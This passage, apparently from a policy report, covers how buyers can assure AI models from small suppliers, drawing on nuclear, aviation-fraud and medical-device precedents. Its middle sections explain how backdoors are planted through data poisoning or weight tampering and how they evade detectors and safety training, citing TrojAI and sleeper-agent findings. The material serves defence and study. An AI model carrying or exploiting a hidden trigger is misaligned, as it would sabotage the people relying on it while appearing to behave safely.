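The plant relies mostly on tests. It can build a replica of the room, install the same cameras and stage leaks of different sizes in good and bad light. Unlike a buyer of relays, it needs to test only one copy of the AI, but the tests must cover enough different situations.

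Training needs a hold point because the plant could not reliably tell from the trained weights that someone had labelled a thousand leaks as shadows. The plant's inspector could check a random sample of the labelled images and record the dataset's hash before the company starts training, then watch the run begin with that dataset.

A survey could show whether the company tracks its versions and tells customers about changes. In a firm of 20 people, these controls may exist only as habits, and the NRC would not accept habits alone. A plant that relies on a survey to accept parts from a distributor must have the manufacturer surveyed too. By the same logic, if the company adapted another firm's base model, the plant would also have to survey that model's developer, which has little reason to admit inspectors for one small sale.

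The model's record is limited evidence of its reliability here, because results from supermarket freezers or from an earlier version would not apply directly to the current version in a pipe room.

None of the methods can verify the last characteristic. Engineers can list most of the ways a relay fails, such as a burnt-out coil or stuck contacts, but they can't do the same for the model. It might miss a leak because of a reflection, a newly painted wall or a worker's white overalls, or because someone planted a backdoor. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. The plant could still use the model if it also installed a humidity sensor that triggered the alarm independently. Safety would then not depend on the model alone, and the plant could dedicate the sensor in the usual way.

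### Forged certificates in jet engines

Aviation parts must also be approved, but a buyer who gets a part after several resales relies heavily on paperwork. An *authorised release certificate* records that an approved inspector has verified a new or repaired part. It carries the inspector's name and a unique tracking number, and the company that issued it must keep a copy. AOG Technics, a British parts broker, sold parts with forged certificates for four and a half years.

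*R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026) gives the judge's account of the fraud. Jose Zamora, the company's sole director, dealt mainly in parts for the CFM56, an engine that powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. At first he altered about 140 apparently genuine certificates that an employee of TAP Air Portugal had emailed to him. From April 2020 he made his own, using editable templates from a graphic designer. He also forged 93 shipping records to make it look as if AOG had bought directly from Safran, one of the engine's two makers.

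Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, which was 90% of its revenue. Customers received emails from a quality director, a quality manager and various sales staff, who were probably all invented. The only people on the payroll were Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family's nanny. According to Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), Zamora ran AOG from his home in Surrey, so a visit might have quickly exposed the deception.

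The false certificates were discovered partly by luck. In early 2023 TAP was discussing the correct configuration of some dampers with the engine's manufacturer. In June TAP mentioned that it had also received new dampers from AOG, and passed on the details of their certificate. The manufacturer replied that the person who had supposedly signed it did not work there. Within three weeks Safran had confirmed that the certificates for TAP's other AOG parts were also false. European and British regulators published warnings in August, and the European regulator told every owner to contact the organisation named on each certificate, which any customer could have done from the start.

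Picken put the known losses at £39.3 million, about nine times the £4.38 million for which AOG had sold the parts. American Airlines had never dealt with AOG, but it found AOG's parts in 28 engines and spent $29.2 million, more than half of it on leasing replacement engines. The defence pointed out that some losses might have been counted twice, but the total also leaves out some of the affected companies and all lost future business.

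Zamora maintained that he believed the parts were airworthy, but the judge replied that it was impossible to tell without genuine documents. Zamora also said he had expected his customers to carry out further checks, but they were entitled to assume that an approved inspector had already done so. Similarly, an AI model could go untested if a small supplier and a prime contractor each assumed that the other had tested it.

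Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 the judge sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison, banned him from acting as a company director for eight years, and postponed decisions on compensation and confiscation. The SFO's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024), a case page updated that day, records that proceedings to recover the proceeds of the crime were continuing.

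The NRC's manual guards against this kind of fraud by requiring buyers to verify that certificates are valid. But it allows a plant to skip surveying a distributor if the distributor acts only as a broker or if shipping records establish the part's origin. AOG was a broker with 93 forged shipping records, so the exception is safe only if the buyer confirms the records with the manufacturer.

AI buyers are better protected in one respect, because digital signatures can't be faked the way paperwork can. But much of the evidence about a model's quality still arrives as ordinary documents. If a start-up sends a PDF of test results from an outside laboratory, the buyer should ask the laboratory for a copy directly.

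### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Medical device makers often use software whose history they can't reconstruct. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. An open base model such as gpt-oss-20b would fit the definition even though its developer is known.

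The standard permits SOUP but requires the device maker to manage the risk. The maker must record each item's name, manufacturer and exact version. If a software failure could injure someone, the maker must also state what the item has to do and what hardware and software it needs, and must check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could cause harm. The maker also needs a procedure for deciding whether to install later updates and fixes.

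How much work a device maker must do depends on the harm the device's software could cause. When classifying the software, the maker must assume it will fail and may count only safeguards outside it. This assumption suits AI because the maker doesn't have to guess a model's failure rate. For instance, a maker could put a mechanical limit on an infusion pump so that no software error could deliver a fatal dose.

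Checking known faults works less well for AI models, because a model usually comes with average scores instead of the list of bugs that a software library has. A device maker that builds on gpt-oss-20b would have to find most of the relevant faults itself.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Approval is harder to maintain when the product keeps changing. When a replacement differs from the original, the nuclear rules require an evaluation of the difference, and the buyer must still verify the critical characteristics. A plant that accepted a new version of its leak detector every month would repeat much of the dedication every month. A joint report by the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators describes the pace of AI development as "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow way of making changes, according to MeriTalk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026)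 proposes that an audit's findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That would stop buyers from relying on outdated results, but they would still need a way to approve the next version.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers get some changes approved in advance. A maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

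The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends, such as retraining the model to work with images from another brand of scanner. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the results a new version must achieve before it can be released under the plan. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The device must keep its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn a model approved to find broken wrists into a tumour detector.

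For the leak detector, a similar plan might allow the company to retrain the model on new images from the same cameras. Each new version would have to match the previous version's detection rate on a set of staged leaks that only the plant holds. Switching to another base model would fall outside the plan and require a new dedication.

These plans have limits that matter when suppliers are small. The maker runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not review each update before release, so a careless or dishonest company could wrongly pass its own model. The risk is lower if the plant holds the test images. A plan also covers only changes that the maker foresees and controls, so it excludes another company's updates to a hosted model that the device relies on.

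## Inspecting a model for hidden backdoors

The leak detector could pass every test the plant runs and still contain a backdoor, which some researchers call a *trojan*. The trigger that activates it might be a sticker in view of the camera or, for a language model, an odd phrase in a document.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the tester doesn't know the trigger and is very unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 30,000, there would be 27 trillion possibilities, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about ten months to try them all. It would also have to recognise the wrong response. Measuring the model's accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, since an attacker has good reason to keep accuracy high.

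An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the weights directly or by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model to link the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Poisoning is a particular worry with small suppliers because the attacker needs no access to the company. An honest start-up could pass on a backdoor that came with its base model or with text it collected from the web.

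### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make bigger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included staff of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a harmless behaviour, which was producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

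The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have been about 600 times as much.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Small suppliers mostly fine-tune existing models, and developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. A company with 1.6 million training records, like EdgeRunner, shouldn't assume that a few hundred poisoned ones are too small a share to matter.

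Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the study does not show how much poisoned data would be needed for subtler sabotage, such as leaving cracked rotor blades out of maintenance summaries. In another experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. A supplier's fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor in the base model, but the rate of decline varied and the researchers could not explain why.

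### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a threat much like the one an AI buyer faces. Another company has trained the model, and the buyer has the finished file but can see little or none of the training data.

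NIST and other test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into rounds by type, from image classifiers to malware detectors. In each detection round they published some labelled models, which competing research teams used to develop detectors, and kept the rest hidden. The teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without internet access, so the teams could not examine those models by hand. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It also held back a second hidden set to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the first by entering repeatedly. Late in the programme, some rounds asked teams to remove backdoors instead of detecting them.

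A detector had to give each model a probability of containing a backdoor. The first scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later switched to the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC makes detectors easy to compare, but a buyer also has to choose the score above which to reject a model, and can't tell from AUC alone how many clean models that cutoff would exclude.

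### Looking for traces in the weights

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the suspect model. The tester first gathers a reference collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, which usually means training them. Software then calculates statistics for the weights in each layer of each model, such as the average, the extremes and the spread. A simple classifier is trained to recognise which combinations of these statistics tend to occur in backdoored models. The tester then calculates the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor.

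Once the classifier exists, checking a model is quick. One team's software checked all the models in each of several rounds in 9 to 12 minutes, although an object-detection round took 34 hours. Assembling the reference collection is harder, because a hospital that buys one unusual model will not have a hundred others of the same design, half of them sabotaged. The check also gives the hospital only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to show the supplier.

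A tester who knows the base model can subtract its weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. The army therefore has another reason to demand proof that its maintenance model came from gpt-oss-20b. But subtraction would hide a backdoor that was already in gpt-oss-20b, because both sets of weights would contain it.

Weight analysis works less well on large models. These models often have far more weights than their task requires, and the traces of a backdoor can spread thinly across those weights. In one team's tests, which kept the data and the type of trigger the same, the detector became less accurate as the models grew.

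### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* starts from a possible misbehaviour and searches for a trigger that would cause it. Suppose the suspect model classifies road signs. The tester takes some clean photographs and picks a possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit". A program then looks for a small patch that makes the model give this answer on all the photographs, repeatedly adjusting the patch to make the answer more likely. The tester repeats this for every other answer the model can give. A large enough patch will fool almost any model, but if one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have learned that patch as a trigger. The tester can confirm this by adding the patch to new photographs.

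Trigger inversion usually needs the model's weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours to examine one object-detection model in a round that allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. The method gives the tester a candidate trigger that anyone can try. Reese and colleagues judge that it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

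Triggers are harder to find in text because a program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount. The Purdue team's tool for large language models, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow, as it might after learning a fixed sentence. Without seeing the weights, the team also used BAIT on three OpenAI models that it had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Some buyers of hosted models may therefore be able to use a similar method.

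### How well the detectors worked

The table gives the best AUC that the teams reported in each round, as a range where there was more than one round.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.77–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents that navigate simulated worlds | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
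| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | No figure | 1.00 |

These scores overstate how well a buyer would do, because they come from whichever detector turned out best, and a buyer has to choose one in advance. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in the second.

The perfect score for large language models comes from a round with only 12 hidden models. If six of them had backdoors, finding all six would still be compatible with missing almost 40% of such models in general. The backdoors were also fairly easy to detect, because every trigger and planted response was a fixed phrase and the organisers used only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Across the whole programme, 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, the kind EdgeRunner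 sells, and the biggest had less than half as many weights as gpt-oss-20b.

NIST also found signs of *overfitting*, where a detector memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Some early entries from a leading team in one image round did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. Later versions narrowed the gap, and NIST saw no evidence that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set.

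NIST tested detectors entered in three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, even though all the models classified images, but one team's detectors became more general with each round. Detectors transferred even less well between types of model, and methods that worked on image models often failed on language models until the teams had substantially reworked them. A vendor's detection rate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor measured it on models like the one for sale.

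### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can develop a weakness that works like a backdoor without anyone planting it. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Detectors also flagged models that had no backdoor but misclassified one category too often. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, although the organisers tried to make their test models accurate and hard to fool.

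The Purdue team built a filter, Ex-Ray, to reduce these false alarms. When a scanner finds a patch that turns one category into another, Ex-Ray checks whether the patch only supplies features that normally distinguish the two. If so, it treats the patch as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by between 2% and 41%.

A natural weakness is still a defect, and the buyer of a safety system should want it fixed. But it isn't evidence of sabotage, and a mistaken accusation might put a 20-person company out of business.

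### What a positive result means

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. The first figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share of backdoored models on the market.

Among 100,000 models, 100 would have backdoors, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, would have backdoors. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models had backdoors, roughly 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

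A buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away about 55 clean models for each one with a backdoor. The result is more useful for the 94,915 models that pass, because only ten of them, or about one in 9,500, would have a backdoor. A model that passes is therefore roughly 90% less likely to have one than an untested model.

Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then verifying with trigger inversion. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 24% of the models that failed both would have a backdoor. The mistakes are probably not independent, since the same natural weakness could fool both methods. But an analyst can judge whether a reconstructed trigger is a patch of grass or an arbitrary symbol that no clean training set would contain.

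### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI scored backdoor removal by *fidelity*, the fractional drop in the attack's success rate multiplied by the fraction of normal accuracy the model kept. If cleaning cut a trigger's success rate from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity would be 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675.

The research company SRI used a method that corrects a model's internal activity while it runs but leaves the backdoor in the weights. The method did well on image classifiers, with a fidelity of at least 0.94, and triggers worked about 7% of the time after treatment. SRI had to train it on 288 other image classifiers, half of them backdoored.

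Large language models were much harder to clean. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. That score overstates the achievement, because a clean model gets full marks if its performance is unchanged. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors, so an entry that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The entry that suppressed triggers most cut their success rate to about 40%, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to 25%, the same as guessing.

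A supplier's ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. In the "sleeper agents" experiments that Reese and colleagues review, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on deliberately difficult prompts sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that improved removal when the trigger was unknown, but the method gives no general guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

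### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners won't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are undetectable in principle. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and study the outputs. An attacker could make any model misbehave only when the input carries a valid digital signature. A tester without the private key can't produce such an input, so no practical number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor.

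The second result is more troubling for a buyer who has the weights. For certain learning methods that use randomly generated features, an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A tester who sees the design, the weights and all the training data still has no efficient way to distinguish the model from one trained without tampering. Both results depend on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The second result covers only those learning methods, so it does not prove that a backdoor in a model like gpt-oss-20b would be undetectable to someone with its weights.

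Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, by never giving the model the suspicious input. Suppose a model estimates the extra fuel an aircraft needs for its cargo, and the true amount is proportional to the weight. The buyer wants the answer for 500 kilograms but fears that 500 might trigger the backdoor. It picks a random number, say 1,312, asks the model about 1,312 and 1,812, and subtracts the first answer from the second to get the answer for 500. Because the number is random, an attacker could not have predicted either question. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most about 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes an error even less likely.

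The trick works because the buyer knows a mathematical rule that the true answers follow. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising steam in a photograph or summarising a maintenance report. Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as evidence that removal could be practical, but most of the removal methods in TrojAI's competition had no mathematical guarantees.

### Newer scanners for language models

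Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible inputs, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Other work from 2026 suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic about simple backdoors, though it remains reasonable for subtle ones and for attackers who know which scanner the buyer will use.

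Microsoft's scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate, which could be as high as about 21%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. In a harder test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

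A scanner can also help an analyst without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a special deployment tag. The method's top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an analyst would know from them what subject to investigate.

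Weight analysis has improved too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation that picks out part of the trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights. It needs no reference collection, which removes the biggest drawback of TrojAI's version. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on new types of trigger, which helps guard against overfitting. But when Khilar adapted the training of 16 models to evade the calculation, it recovered none of their triggers. In the eight of these models that used a simple disguise, the backdoor still worked every time. A supplier that plants a backdoor could make the same adjustment if it knew about the method.

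Buyers may find it easier to defend against an outsider who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't use the labels on poisoned examples to create the kind of secret that protects a digital signature. The model learns to recognise the trigger by training on those examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggering or harmless, could repeat the training and learn any rule the attacker can plant this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

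However, a buyer who inspects a new model has no marked examples and may get them only after an attack. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule from such examples, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor into the weights directly or control the randomness in training, as Goldwasser's attacker does, although a dishonest supplier can do both.

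Buyers can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use by running a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which probes detected that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers had trained them without the trigger. The army could run a probe beside its maintenance model and send suspicious summaries to a mechanic, though few hosted services would allow a probe.

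## What acceptance tests can show about reliability

A model without a backdoor can still perform poorly. A buyer can check its performance with an *acceptance test*, which a product must pass before the buyer starts using it. The buyer gives the model realistic work and counts the mistakes. How much the buyer can conclude from that count depends on the number of cases, how the buyer chose them and who judged the answers.

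### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the army wants its maintenance model to omit a safety fault from at most one summary in 1,000. It will accept the model only if it makes no such mistake during the test.

Let p be the share of reports on which the model fails. The model handles one randomly chosen report correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen reports with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the army wants 95% confidence, a model that fails at the highest tolerable rate should have only a 5% chance of passing. In general that chance should be 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

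n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.001, the army needs 2,995 reports. At 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases and one in a million takes about three million. A perfect score on 142 questions, the number in EdgeRunner's cyber test, would show only that the failure rate was probably below 2.1%.

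A pass at 95% confidence means that a model whose failure rate is just over the limit would have passed about 5% of the time. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If 40 companies each submit a model that fails slightly more than once in 1,000 reports, about two will pass. A company that submits the same model ten times, with new reports each time, has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The army should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep a record of them.

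The test can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 reports, half the rate the army allows, still has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 reports and being rejected. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would have to fail only about once in 28,000 reports. The army can make the test fairer by allowing some failures, but it then needs more cases to keep the same confidence.

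| Failures allowed | Reports needed | Chance of passing if twice as good as required | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 12 | About 19,400 | 82% | Over 99% |

If a mechanic needs ten minutes to check each summary against the original report, checking 2,995 takes about 500 hours and checking 19,400 takes more than 3,200. A buyer that wants to save labour will therefore prefer the test that allows no failures, but under that test a 20-person company with a good product may lose its only contract through bad luck.

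### Testing situations instead of copies

A buyer who tests 300 chips drawn at random from a lot of 10,000 learns something about the other 9,700, because chips in a lot differ and the sample reflects those differences. Copies of a model have identical weights, so the army would learn little more from running 300 copies on the same report than from running one. Language models often generate their words partly at random, so running the same report repeatedly does show how much the answers vary. But to learn how the model handles other reports, the army has to test it on a random sample of reports from real work that the supplier has not seen.

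The formula assumes that the cases are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose 30 mechanics wrote 100 reports each. If one mechanic uses abbreviations that the model handles badly, many of that mechanic's reports will fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between failures within a group. Even with r as low as 0.05, the 3,000 reports are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. A test without failures would then support a limit on the failure rate of about one in 170 instead of one in 1,000. The army would learn more if hundreds of mechanics wrote a few reports each.

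### The mix of work a model will meet

A failure rate applies only to a particular *operating profile*, meaning the situations in which a component is used and how often each occurs. Suppose the maintenance model fails on 0.1% of routine reports and 10% of reports about battle damage. In peacetime, battle damage might account for 5% of the reports from a unit on patrol abroad. The overall failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. If fighting raises the share to 30%, the same model's failure rate becomes 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.1%, which is roughly five times as high.

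A model can also pass the army's test and still have this weakness. Of 2,995 reports drawn at random in peacetime, only about 150 would concern battle damage. If the model got all 150 right, the army could rule out only failure rates above about 2% on such reports. A model that failed on 2% of them, and on nothing else, would just meet the limit of one in 1,000 in peacetime, but its failure rate in wartime would be six times the limit.

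The army can avoid this surprise by testing each kind of report separately and then calculating the overall failure rate for whatever mix it expects. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 on battle damage alone, it would need 2,995 battle-damage reports. It may not have that many, in which case it may have to write realistic ones.

Recalculating works only if the model does as well on each kind of report in the new setting as it did in the old one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. One operating system, for example, failed much more often at some sites than at others.

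In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew, despite the system's long experience in other conditions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Patriot had undergone decades of testing and had a much narrower job than a language model. A Defense Science Board task force found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no way to question the sensor data.

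An enemy can deliberately change the conditions in which a system is used. At a trial in Alaska in 2025, attack drones from two suppliers, AV and Dragoon, did poorly under electronic jamming, according to C4ISRNET's *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025). One crashed into a hill after repeatedly failing to find its target. The organisers said it was too early to diagnose the cause, so the trial does not show that AI was at fault. Still, the results give a buyer that expects jamming in use a reason to include it in the acceptance test.

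### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Civil aircraft makers often have to show that a critical system will have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which even at that rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Nobody can confirm an extremely low failure rate by testing alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

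The same difficulty appears in more modest jobs when a model makes many decisions. Suppose the nuclear plant's leak detector examines one image a second and the plant will tolerate one false alarm a year. That is about 31.5 million images a year, so the plant needs a false alarm rate below one in 31.5 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the plant would have to run the detector for three years without a false alarm. It could finish in a month by monitoring 36 rooms at once, but only if the other rooms were similar enough to the one the detector is meant for.

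Some AI components are easier to test than flight controls because they run less often. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in about 16 days. They added that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking is the main limit on testing the maintenance model. A data centre could summarise three million reports fairly quickly, but mechanics would need 500,000 hours to check the summaries at ten minutes each.

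The army could ask another AI model to check the summaries, but it would have to measure how many bad summaries the checker misses. If the checker misses half of them at random, a clean result on 2,995 reports supports an upper limit of only one bad summary in 500. The result could be much weaker evidence if both models were built on the same base model and overlooked the same faults.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If progress had continued at the same rate, the program would have needed 23 fixes to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Because testing finds common faults before rare ones, each improvement takes longer than the one before. In data that Littlewood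 and Strigini took from a military command system, making the software about three and a half times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much running time.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry with AI, because retraining a model to correct one kind of mistake can change its answers to other inputs. So the army can't simply add the retrained model's test successes to those of the old version.

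Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the buyer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the buyer would first have to observe a billion. The exact rule depends on how one represents knowing nothing, but no reasonable choice would let 1,000 hours of testing justify the same confidence about a billion.

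Acceptance tests can show that software meets ordinary standards of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A buyer who skips the measurement where it is possible may miss a chance to reduce risk. Many AI components also replace people who make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a surgical robot, which might reduce the danger to patients even if it were far less reliable than an aircraft's controls.

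### What other evidence adds

An engineer can trust a new bridge without a long record of use, because the theory is well understood and the builder can make the bridge stronger than necessary. Software is harder to trust in advance, because a program that handles a heavy workload may still fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs. Passing a harsh test therefore doesn't guarantee success in mild conditions. AI models share this weakness, and no established theory predicts which inputs will make them fail.

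A supplier's record may also give a buyer confidence. If all n of its earlier products met their requirements, and the buyer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67% after one success and 80% after three. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes, far more than most AI start-ups have had time for. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that somebody verified the earlier successes and that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

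The army can combine such a record with a test. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 95% chance that the maintenance model fails once in 10,000 reports and a 5% chance that it fails once in 100. The expected failure rate is then about one in 1,700. The model now handles 300 reports without a mistake. A model that failed once in 100 would do this only about 5% of the time, so the probability of the higher failure rate drops from 5% to about 0.3%, and the expected failure rate falls to about one in 7,900. Without the reviewer's earlier belief, the same 300 reports would support only the claim that the model fails less than about once in 100.

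The result depends heavily on whether the 95% was justified. A reviewer who started at 50%, the formula's value for a company with no record, would arrive at about one in 1,700 after the test, which is where the more confident reviewer started.

When a buyer relies on expert judgement alone, the expert's remaining doubt can matter more than the estimate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what a cautious buyer can conclude from an expert's claim about a failure probability. An expert might be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but have no idea how it behaves otherwise. In the worst case, the model always fails if the expert is wrong, which makes the chance of failure on the first use just over 5%. Even a short test rules out a model that always fails, so judgement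 and testing work better together than either does alone.

Acceptance tests do not show reliability to aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini considered a buyer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only 1,000 hours. That buyer has to be almost convinced that the system is this reliable before the test begins.

### How test scores mislead buyers

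Few suppliers offer scores on random samples of the buyer's own work. They usually offer scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks that many developers use to compare models. Even honestly reported benchmark scores can overstate how well a model will do.

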